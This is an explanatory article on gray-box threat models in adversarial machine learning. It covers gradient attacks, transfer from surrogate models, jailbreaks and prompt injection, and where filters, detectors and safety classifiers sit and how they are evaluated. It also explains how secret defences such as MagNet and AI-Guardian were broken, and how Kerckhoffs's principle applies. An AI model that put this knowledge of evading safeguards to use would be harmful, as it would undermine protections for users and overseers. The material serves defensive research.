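# Gray-box threat models in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence

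## Basic terms of attacks and defences in machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. An attacker faces both a model, which is the trained network that does the task, and a defence, which is anything the owner has added to make attacks fail. The attacker may know one but not the other. For example, some developers publish their models in full, while a company that builds a service on such a model may keep its filters secret. "Gray-box" has several meanings; here it means that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights but not the defence. Relying on the attacker's ignorance is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

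Most of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, where the mathematics is simplest. It carries over to language models with a few changes.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. When the input is a picture, x is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour one, and the classes might be kinds of animal. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give a compact description of how a neural network gets from one to the other. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted, and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these raw scores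 are the logits, z(x). A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can treat them as probabilities:

h(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for panda, gibbon and dog become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class, c(x), is the class with the highest score, here panda.

Training also needs a measure of error, the loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Engineers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the network can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one entry per pixel. A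 positive entry means that slightly brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means that slightly darkening it does.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct class and ε is the largest change the attacker will make to any one pixel. The attack changes every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.

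Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a slight change can matter using a linear model, whose score is the sum of each input number times its weight. If the attacker shifts every input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up, and the score rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of input numbers. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while n grows with the size of the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a limit of 0.007 per number, the score shifts by about 10.5, which in a logit is enough to overturn odds of 30,000 to 1. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

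Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already shown this contrast on handwritten digits. When noise made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed for that particular network, fooled it every time. Knowing the network lets the attacker work out the direction of the change.

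### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues gave these inputs their name, adversarial examples. The definition has stayed much the same since, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state it as two conditions. With an explicit bound on the first, an input x′ is an adversarial example for x when

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

where D is a measure of distance and c*(x) is the true class. In words: x′ is close to x, and the classifier gets it wrong. A targeted attack asks for more, namely that the classifier give one particular wrong answer that the attacker has picked in advance.

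The distance D is usually measured in one of three ways. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. None matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In the best-known example, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, a network labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", although the photograph looks unchanged to a person. The alteration was limited to 0.007 under L∞, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

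Closeness is partly a convention of the image field. An attacker who disguises malware to get it past a classifier does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still does its damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point but still defends the small-change definition, because it is precise enough to test and a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules. Theorists are still studying this definition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from essentially the 2013 version.

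### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. In that respect it is a classifier with a very large number of classes, and the terms logit, softmax and gradient keep their meanings. But an attacker who can change a pixel's value by 0.007 can't make such a small change to a token, because any change replaces it with a different token. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, name this as one of the main difficulties in applying adversarial examples to text.

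The attacker's aim usually differs too. A jailbreak, in that taxonomy, is an attack by the user of a system that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for example to obtain help that the model would otherwise refuse. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that

Judge(LLM(P), G) = 1

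where G is a harmful goal and the judge is a model that decides whether the answer fulfils it. No distance appears in the formula. The prompt can be of any length and need not resemble anything, which leaves the attacker far more room than an ε does.

Jailbreaks also range from narrow ones, which unlock one specific behaviour, to universal ones, which work across a whole class of forbidden requests and are what developers fear most.

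Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. Language models have no firm way of separating instructions from data, and applications built on them combine text from several sources, some more trustworthy than others, into one prompt. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies text that competes with the application designer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants such text somewhere the model will read it, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim is then often the user. Defences against misuse of a deployed language model are called safeguards.

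### Where a defence can sit

A defence can stand before the model, beside it, after it or inside it.

Before the model, a transformation g changes the input, and the defended system is the composition

h(g(x))

where h is the model. Athalye and colleagues describe a common design in which g(x) is nearly equal to x: it might remove noise from an image in the hope of removing the attacker's changes along with it. For text, g might paraphrase the prompt. The attacker in a gray-box setting knows h and can compute its gradients, but the system that will receive the attack is h(g(x)), and a change that works on the first may not survive g.

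A filter can stand in the same position. It blocks, or sometimes rewrites, whatever it classes as harmful.

A detector is a second classifier, d, that runs alongside the model and returns 1 for a suspicious input and 0 otherwise. The system returns the model's output h(x) when d(x) = 0 and rejects the input when d(x) = 1. Some detectors examine only the input, while others use the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce. A linear probe is a detector of the second kind that adds very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

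An output filter, r, is applied after the model and gives r(h(x)). Language-model services often filter both the prompt and the answer, which Xin and colleagues write as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). An attack on such a system succeeds only if the prompt passes the first filter, the answer passes the second, and the answer is still harmful.

The last option is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct answers to them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits, its error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarially trained models have usually lost some accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training fits the gray-box threat model less well than the other defences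 because it is built into the weights, so an attacker who has the finished weights also has the defence. The attacker lacks the defence only if they hold another version of the network, such as the public one from before the extra training.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts language-model defences into six stages. It separates filters that block a prompt from methods that rewrite it, and counts interventions in the model's computation as a separate stage. Deployed safeguards tend to combine defences from different stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. An intermediate version, which used a small classifier model instead of a probe for screening,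 sent about a tenth of the traffic to the second stage. The researchers also replaced separate input and output filters with a classifier that assesses the answer together with the request, because an answer can appear harmless alone but be harmful in context. An outsider who receives a refusal from such a system has no obvious way to tell which part produced it.

### Threat models, surrogates and transfer

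A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goals (causing any error or a particular one), capabilities (how large a change they can make and how many attempts they get) and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, since without it no experiment could count against the defender's claim. The two extremes of knowledge are white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, and black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can only send queries. A query is one input submitted to the system together with the output it returns, which may be a full set of scores, a single label or a piece of text.

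An attacker who lacks the target's weights cannot compute its gradients. A common workaround is to build or borrow a stand-in model, called a surrogate, attack it, and send the result to the target. The attack transfers if it also succeeds there. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* contains the first measurements of transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six small digit classifiers and tried them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair, so transfer between a given pair of models can't be relied on without testing.

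Surrogate models have been good enough for attacks on commercial services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers saw only the labels that a remote classifier from the company MetaMind returned. They trained a surrogate on those labels and used it to make adversarial examples, 84.24% of which the remote model misclassified. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, using 800 queries. These systems are old, and there is no sign that they had a defence designed to stop such attacks.

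An attacker can also use an undefended network as a surrogate for a defended version of it, which is close to the gray-box case. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on their original digit network and tested them on a version defended by adversarial training. The error rate was 19.6%, against 89.4% for the original network under attack, so an attacker who knew only the undefended network lost most of the benefit. Examples made directly on the defended network did no better, with an error rate of 17.9%. Knowing the defence gave no advantage in this test, probably because a one-step attack is too crude to exploit the extra knowledge.

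### Success rates and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack achieves its goal. It is easy to compute for image classifiers because the true class is known. For jailbreaks, somebody has to decide what counts as a harmful answer, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the choice of judge affects the apparent strength of both attacks and defences. In their red-team tests, for example, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many items on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards. They recorded a serious vulnerability only when a single attack produced harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

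Whether a reported success rate refers to the bare model or the whole system matters just as much. One attack that Xin and colleagues tested succeeded on 99% of harmful goals against the open-weight model Mistral-7B alone, but averaged over six filters, only 4% of its attempts went undetected. Another attack succeeded on only 42% of goals against the bare model, yet 64% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Not all of those attempts succeeded, since some of the answers were harmless. Xin and colleagues took these attacks from earlier work aimed mostly at models without filters, so the figures describe attackers who had not prepared for the filters they faced.

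A filter that blocked every input would score perfectly on a test made up only of attacks, so an evaluation also needs the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that a defence wrongly blocks. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system refuses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate inputs. Xin and colleagues measured both detection and false positives by pairing each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. This is a hard test because a filter that responds only to the topic will fail it.

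In a deployed service, harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low refusal rate can block many legitimate requests. An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 of every million exchanges. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. If ten of those million exchanges came from attackers and the newer version caught all of them, it would still flag about fifty legitimate requests for each attack. Computation is also a constraint, since the earlier version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%.

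Anthropic made this choice publicly with its language model Claude Fable 5. After outside researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In biology, the company had gone further, launching the model with almost all queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85%. The company says this took more than a looser threshold, and that staff rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, including legitimate ones.

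## What gray-box means and what the attacker is missing

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture and parameters but "is unaware of the defense strategy that is being used". The paper's defences transform each picture before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG or rebuilding it from small patches of clean pictures. If g is the transformation and h is the network, the defended system computes h(g(x)), and the attacker knows h but not g. To simulate this attacker, Guo and colleagues computed adversarial pictures against an ordinary image network, passed them through g, and measured how often the same network classified them correctly.

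An "unaware" attacker may believe that the model has no protection, or may expect some protection without knowing what it is. The experiment covers only the first kind, since the attack made no allowance for any transformation. An attacker who suspected a defence could try to allow for it, for instance by altering each picture well beyond the point where the undefended network first gets it wrong. Later definitions differ on this. In *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), the gray-box attacker does not know that a defence is in place. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an attacker who knows the model and its training data but not the defence, which fits either reading.

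### Three grades of attacker knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a finer scale. They studied detectors, and they graded attackers on a classifier h by what they know about its detector d:

- The zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples for h and does not know that d exists. This is the unaware attacker.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme is in place and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This is the partly informed attacker.
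- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. This is the fully informed attacker.

Each grade has its own test. For the unaware attacker, the evaluator runs a strong attack on h and checks whether d flags the results. For the fully informed attacker, the evaluator writes a new loss function that rewards fooling h while evading d. Carlini and Wagner call this the most difficult step, because a badly chosen loss makes a weak detector look strong. For the partly informed attacker, the evaluator trains a surrogate on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it with full access, and tests whether the examples transfer to the real system.

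A better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information, so the best attacks available at the three grades must satisfy

success(unaware) ≤ success(partly informed) ≤ success(fully informed)

Carlini and Wagner use this ordering to save work. If the unaware attacker succeeds, the other two can copy the attack, and if the fully informed attacker fails, the other two will fail as well. The middle test is therefore informative only when the unaware attacker fails and the fully informed one succeeds. But the ordering holds for the best possible attacks, and researchers run particular attacks, which may not be the best. This is how Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack could do slightly worse with knowledge of the defended network than without it.

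Carlini and Wagner credit the three grades to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013. That paper has only two grades, perfect and limited knowledge, and both concern the classifier. One test case was a PDF malware classifier, which was itself the security device, so there was no separate defence for the attacker to be unaware of. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained classifier or its training data, and had to train a surrogate on data from a similar source. Carlini and Wagner graded the attacker's knowledge of the defence instead of the model, and added an attacker who does not know that a defence exists.

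The older scale remained in use. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, write the attacker's knowledge as a list,

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. A hat marks anything the attacker can only estimate. A white-box attacker has the whole list, and a typical gray-box attacker has (D̂, X, f, ŵ). That attacker lacks the weights, which are exactly what the gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues has, and the list has no entry for a defence.

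The meaning of "zero-knowledge" also varies between papers. Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker who can only send queries, though they point out that such an attacker's knowledge is never really zero. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows roughly what it is for and that its inputs are pixels. Carlini and Wagner use the term for an attacker who has the complete model.

### Incompatible uses of the word

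Some authors use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the defence well and lacks only its parameters. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defends a classifier with a set of additional networks and assumes that the attacker always has the classifier. Its "graybox" attacker also knows the structure, settings and training data of the additional networks, but not their trained parameters. The paper uses "blackbox" for an attacker who has the classifier but not the parameters of the defence, and tests this case with attacks on the bare classifier. Guo and colleagues call the same test gray-box.

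*Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) assumes a gray-box attacker who knows the model and the defence method but not the defence's parameters. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), the attacker knows the whole mechanism but not the secret key that determines how the defence scrambles the pixels.

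In other papers, the gray-box attacker lacks the model's weights. *Shield* (2018), which combines random JPEG compression with a vote among several retrained networks, reports that it stops up to 98% of gray-box attacks. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, explain that this attacker knew the architecture but not the weights or the defence. They then test two more "gray-box" attackers who know the defence and its settings. One has the weights of some of the networks and the other has none, so none of the three attackers matches the definition of Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues report that their best defence stops 60% of gray-box attacks, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 98% for *Shield*, whose attacker knew much less.

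In recent work on language models, "gray-box" often describes what an interface returns. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, last updated in 2026), a review of 272 studies, defines gray-box access as access to limited signals such as log-probabilities. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) applies the word to an attacker who sees only an interface and the probabilities it returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls that access "blackbox (with logits)".

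| Source | Model architecture | Model weights | Design of the defence | Parameters or key of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | known | known | unknown | unknown |
| Meng | known | known | known | unknown |
| *Shield* | known | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Wang and colleagues | known | known | known | unknown |
| MaungMaung and colleagues | known | known only for the public pre-trained model | known | unknown |
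| Biggio and Roli | usually known | unknown | no separate defence | no separate defence |
| Hong and colleagues | not specified | unknown, but log-probabilities or similar signals are visible | not specified | not specified |

Other uses do not fit these columns. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) equates grey-box attacks with transfer attacks, using the term for a method. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to any partial information, including logs and documentation.

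*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) gives the recent definition closest to that of Guo and colleagues. Its gray-box attacker may know which language model plans the robot's actions but has no access to the hardware safety filters. But knowing the model's name gives the attacker its weights only if the developer has published them.

### A checklist of secret components

Athalye and colleagues advise authors to list what the attacker knows rather than define the terms again. Their list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and, if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can send queries and what those queries return. They accept that a defender may keep some of this secret, but think a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also reject artificial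 limits on the attacker's computation, and do not count one defence as more robust than another because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Two surveys make similar requests. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box, so it asks each paper to state what the attacker does and does not know. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", adds the question of whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

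The list of Athalye and colleagues treats the defended system as a single object. An attacker who knows the model but not the defence has a different answer for each, so the questions have to separate them:

1. Does the attacker have the architecture and weights of the network that actually answers, or only those of a related network?
2. Does the attacker know how the developers trained that network, and on what data?
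3. Does the attacker know that a defence exists?
4. Does the attacker know the design of the defence and how its builders trained it?
5. Does the attacker have the trained parameters, thresholds or key of the defence?
6. If the system uses randomness, does the attacker know the values drawn or only their distribution?
7. Can the attacker query the defended system, how often, and does it return text, a label or scores?
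8. Can the attacker prepare the attack after the defence is final, or can the defender still change it?

For a gray-box attacker, as Guo and colleagues define the term, the answer to question 1 is the network itself, and the answers to questions 4 and 5 are no. Question 3 separates the unaware attacker from one who suspects something. For a partly informed attacker, the answers to questions 3 and 4 are yes, and the answer to question 5 is no. The definition does not answer question 7, although an attacker who can send queries may be able to work out some of the other answers.

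Applying the checklist to the paper by Wang and colleagues reveals a contradiction. Their defence gives the network a second output and rejects any input for which the two outputs do not match according to a stored table. The grey-box attacker knows this method in the threat model, but in a later passage does not know the defence exists. This matters because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an attacker who knows about the second output can target both with a combined loss, while one who does not will change only the first, and the mismatch will reveal the attack.

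If the answer to question 3 is "no", the test is also easy to pass. Carlini and Wagner say that any detector should trivially catch an unaware attacker, and Athalye and colleagues call a threat model with an entirely oblivious attacker "unrealistic". A defence must pass this test, but passing is poor evidence that it would stop an attacker who expected it.

### Six boundary cases

A detector attached to a public model is the clearest example of a gray-box setting. The attacker can confirm that h(x′) is wrong before sending anything, and is uncertain only about d(x′). When the classifier and the detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner likewise give the partly informed attacker the classifier, so that the test measures what the detector adds. The setting is still gray-box if the detector uses the model's internal activations, as the one in *DAFAR* does. The attacker can compute those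 activations too, and lacks only the network that processes them and the threshold for rejection.

Private safety fine-tuning of a public model is harder to classify. Suppose a company downloads a network with weights w, trains it further to refuse certain requests, and serves the result with weights w + Δ. The attacker has w but not Δ. The setting is gray-box if the public network counts as the model and the extra training as the defence. But the model and the defence share the same weights, and the attacker does not have the network the company serves. Unlike in the detector case, the attacker therefore cannot be sure what the model will output.

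Researchers use conflicting names for this situation. Guo and colleagues retrained their network on transformed pictures, attacked it using the ordinary network, and called the setting black-box. MaungMaung and colleagues call a similar setting gray-box, where the attacker has the public pre-trained model but not the privately fine-tuned one. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) also uses "grey-box", for an attacker who can query a fine-tuned language model and knows the original model and the fine-tuning procedure.

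The fine-tuning method does not settle the matter either. LoRA, which MaungMaung and colleagues use for some of their models, freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the network's layers. The private weights are then separate from the public ones, but every answer depends on both. When model and defence are inseparable, Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking the unprotected and the defended network with only black-box access to each and comparing the results. The term "gray-box" is defensible here if the author says that the attacker has the public model from which the deployed network was fine-tuned. How much that model helps the attacker depends on how well attacks transfer from it to the deployed network.

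A hidden system prompt can fit the definition. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's message, and Hong and colleagues count such prompts among the guardrails that constrain a language model. If s is the hidden text, the service computes h(s, x), which has the form of an input transformation where g adds s in front of x. An attacker who has the weights of an open model but not s is therefore in a gray-box position, and usually a partly informed one, since operators commonly use system prompts. However, a prompt that only sets the tone of the answers is not a defence. Hong and colleagues also list the leaking of system prompts as a known weakness of deployed models, so the prompt may not stay secret.

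When a defence draws a random transformation for each input, the attacker may know everything except the draw. One defence tested by Guo and colleagues keeps each pixel value with probability one half and reconstructs the rest, so the same picture takes a different form each time. Athalye and colleagues classify an attacker who has the model, the defence and the distribution of the random values as white-box. This seems right because, if the system makes the draw only after the input arrives, even the defender doesn't know the values in advance, and the attacker can prepare for the whole distribution. The setting becomes gray-box when the method or the distribution is also secret. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues raise this possibility for the defence that rebuilds pictures from patches, which they say may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details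 of the process.

*MagNet* is less clear on this point. Its defence picks one of several networks at random, and Meng argues that an attacker who cannot predict the choice must find an example that works against all of them. To find one directly, the attacker would need all the networks, which would make the attacker white-box by the convention of Athalye and colleagues.

An open-weight language model with trained-in refusals is not a gray-box target, because the defence is part of the published weights, as with adversarial training. The attacker may not know which examples the developer used in training, and Biggio and Roli would count that as a gap in the attacker's knowledge. But the attacker can still run the model to see how it will respond, and can compute any gradient. Hong and colleagues note that an attacker with this access can also change the model, for example by training the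 refusals away. If a company runs the same model behind a secret filter, the attacker knows the model but not the filter, as with a public model and a detector.

A hosted chatbot whose model and filters are both hidden is a black-box target. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) says this attacker can send prompts, observe the responses, including refusals, and use surrogate models. If the interface also returns log-probabilities, Hong and colleagues would call the access gray-box, but the attacker still has neither the weights nor the defence. When a developer publishes a description of its safeguards, an attacker can know more about the defence than about the model, which reverses the usual gray-box position. Anthropic, for example, has publicly described the design of its classifiers but keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Guo and colleagues'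 definition applies to a hosted chatbot only if it runs on a model with public weights and the attacker finds out which one.

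## Kerckhoffs's principle and the difference between a secret key and a secret design

A gray-box threat model, as Guo and colleagues define it, lets the defender rely on a secret method. Cryptographers have warned against this since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* and set six requirements for military field ciphers. Under the second, a cipher system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Under the third, correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. These requirements addressed a practical concern, since the telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies had to protect, and an army that relied on a secret codebook lost its protection once the enemy captured a copy.

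Claude Shannon shortened the requirement in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should expect the enemy to learn the whole design immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers as the principle of open design. Under this principle, protection should depend on attackers lacking particular keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on their ignorance of the mechanism.

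### The argument for keeping only a key secret

The first of the argument's three premises is that designs leak. Everyone who builds, runs or repairs a system knows something about it, and an enemy can bribe staff, capture equipment or run the software under a debugger. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin has recalled a former US National Security Agency official saying that the agency routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. An attacker may also infer a design from how the system behaves.

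The second premise is that designs are slow to replace, because somebody has to invent, test and distribute a new one, and the system is exposed in the meantime. The third is that a key is small, so few people need to hold it and its owner can change it quickly. If all three are true, a sensible designer makes the system's security depend on the key alone.

The first premise applies to machine learning without much change, but the other two are less certain. A company may be able to retrain a filter within days, while changing a key tied to a network's weights may require a full training run.

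Kerckhoffs's principle forbids depending on a secret design but does not require anyone to publish the design. Governments often keep the ciphers for classified material secret, even though these may be as strong as public ones. The case for publication also assumes that outside reviewers will find faults the designers missed. Saltzer and Schroeder rely on this assumption too when they argue that, if only the keys are secret, many people can examine the mechanism without weakening it. A company that does not describe its filter can therefore still comply with the principle, provided the filter would hold against an attacker who had read a full description.

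### Two tests for a legitimate secret

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new one when the old one leaks, and if an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

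One of their examples fails the second condition. Suppose the defender adds the same secret vector v to the model's output every time. The attacker has the model and calculates that a certain picture produces logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for panda, gibbon and dog. The defended service returns 1.7, 1.4 and 0.2 for the same picture. Subtraction gives

v = (1.7, 1.4, 0.2) − (2.0, 1.0, 0.0) = (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2)

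After one query, the attacker knows the whole secret and can predict every output of the service. Returning only the label would only slow the attacker down. With this v, the service's label switches from panda to gibbon where the model's own panda logit is exactly 0.7 above its gibbon logit. An attacker who finds a picture at that point learns the difference between the first two entries of v, and only such differences affect the label.

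In the other example, the service draws a new random vector for every query from a publicly known distribution. The same subtraction then reveals only a value that the service has already discarded, and old values carry no information about the next one. The randomness is therefore a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs's principle, but not necessarily a strong defence, since the attacker can look for an input that works on average over the known distribution.

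*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) describes a published defence that failed in much the same way as the fixed vector. In AI-Guardian, the defender publishes an image classifier but runs a protected version of it. This version replaces certain pixels of every picture with a fixed pattern, which makes the network return its labels in a shuffled order, and then restores the original order. The choice of pixels, the pattern and the shuffled order are secret. The attacker has the classifier and can see the protected version's logits, so this is a gray-box setting.

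The replaced pixels cannot affect the output, so changing one pixel at a time reveals them. This took 785 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel picture. Carlini worked out the label order from the public classifier without any queries, and found the pattern by fitting it to answers already collected. Each of the three methods perfectly recovered its part of the secret in all 100 models he tried it on. On the models that AI-Guardian's developers had released, the attack reduced robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

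Kerckhoffs's principle also explains why Carlini and colleagues reject the unaware attacker as a basis for claiming robustness. That attacker does not know the design, so a defence that has stopped only this attacker may depend entirely on keeping its design secret. They call stopping such an attacker a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had included the unaware attacker in their three grades only to show that some detectors failed even against it. According to the 2019 paper, they regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing their work to support that threat model.

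### MagNet and attacks from copies

Several defences have tried to follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the method and keeping a key secret. MagNet, which Meng compares to a cipher, uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce ordinary pictures. If an autoencoder reproduces an input badly, MagNet rejects the input. Otherwise it gives the classifier the reproduction instead of the original, to try to remove the attacker's changes. The key is a random choice among several autoencoders.

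Meng trained eight autoencoders for MagNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a penalty for resembling one another. Adversarial examples made for one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when MagNet used that same autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used any other. When MagNet chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, the average of the eight cases. An attacker who picks one autoencoder at random guesses correctly one time in eight, so the choice is equivalent to a key of only three bits. MagNet was protected mainly because examples made for one autoencoder rarely worked on another.

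The experiment was an easy test of that finding. The attack tried to fool only one autoencoder at a time, at the setting that produces the weakest examples. Meng had removed the detectors because the attack could not handle them, and considered stronger examples unfair without the detectors in place. Meng also did not test an attack that tried to fool all eight autoencoders at once.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran such an attack on MagNet without using any of the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for pictures that fooled the classifier through all 32 while also passing the detectors. To leave a margin for error, they made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary pictures instead of 0.1%. The resulting pictures fooled the real MagNet in 99% of cases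 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 100% on CIFAR-10 (colour pictures), even though the attacks were targeted. MagNet did force the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average L2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner call a slight increase.

MagNet's random choice passes both tests for a legitimate secret, because the defender can draw again for every picture and knowing one draw does not help predict the next. The autoencoders' trained parameters are also secret, and the defender can replace them by training new ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked without extracting either secret. They therefore recommend that anyone claiming gray-box security test the defence against attacks built on a copy of it, not only against attacks built on the undefended model.

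### Keys inside the network

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, cite Kerckhoffs and build the key into the classifier. They retrain it so that ordinary pictures keep its internal activations within chosen limits, and treat any input that breaks a limit as an attack. The key is the choice of which activations to restrict, and to what range. A manufacturer could sell home and industrial versions of a device with different keys, so that attacks developed on the cheaper home version would fail on the industrial one. The check adds almost no computation, which matters for battery-powered devices.

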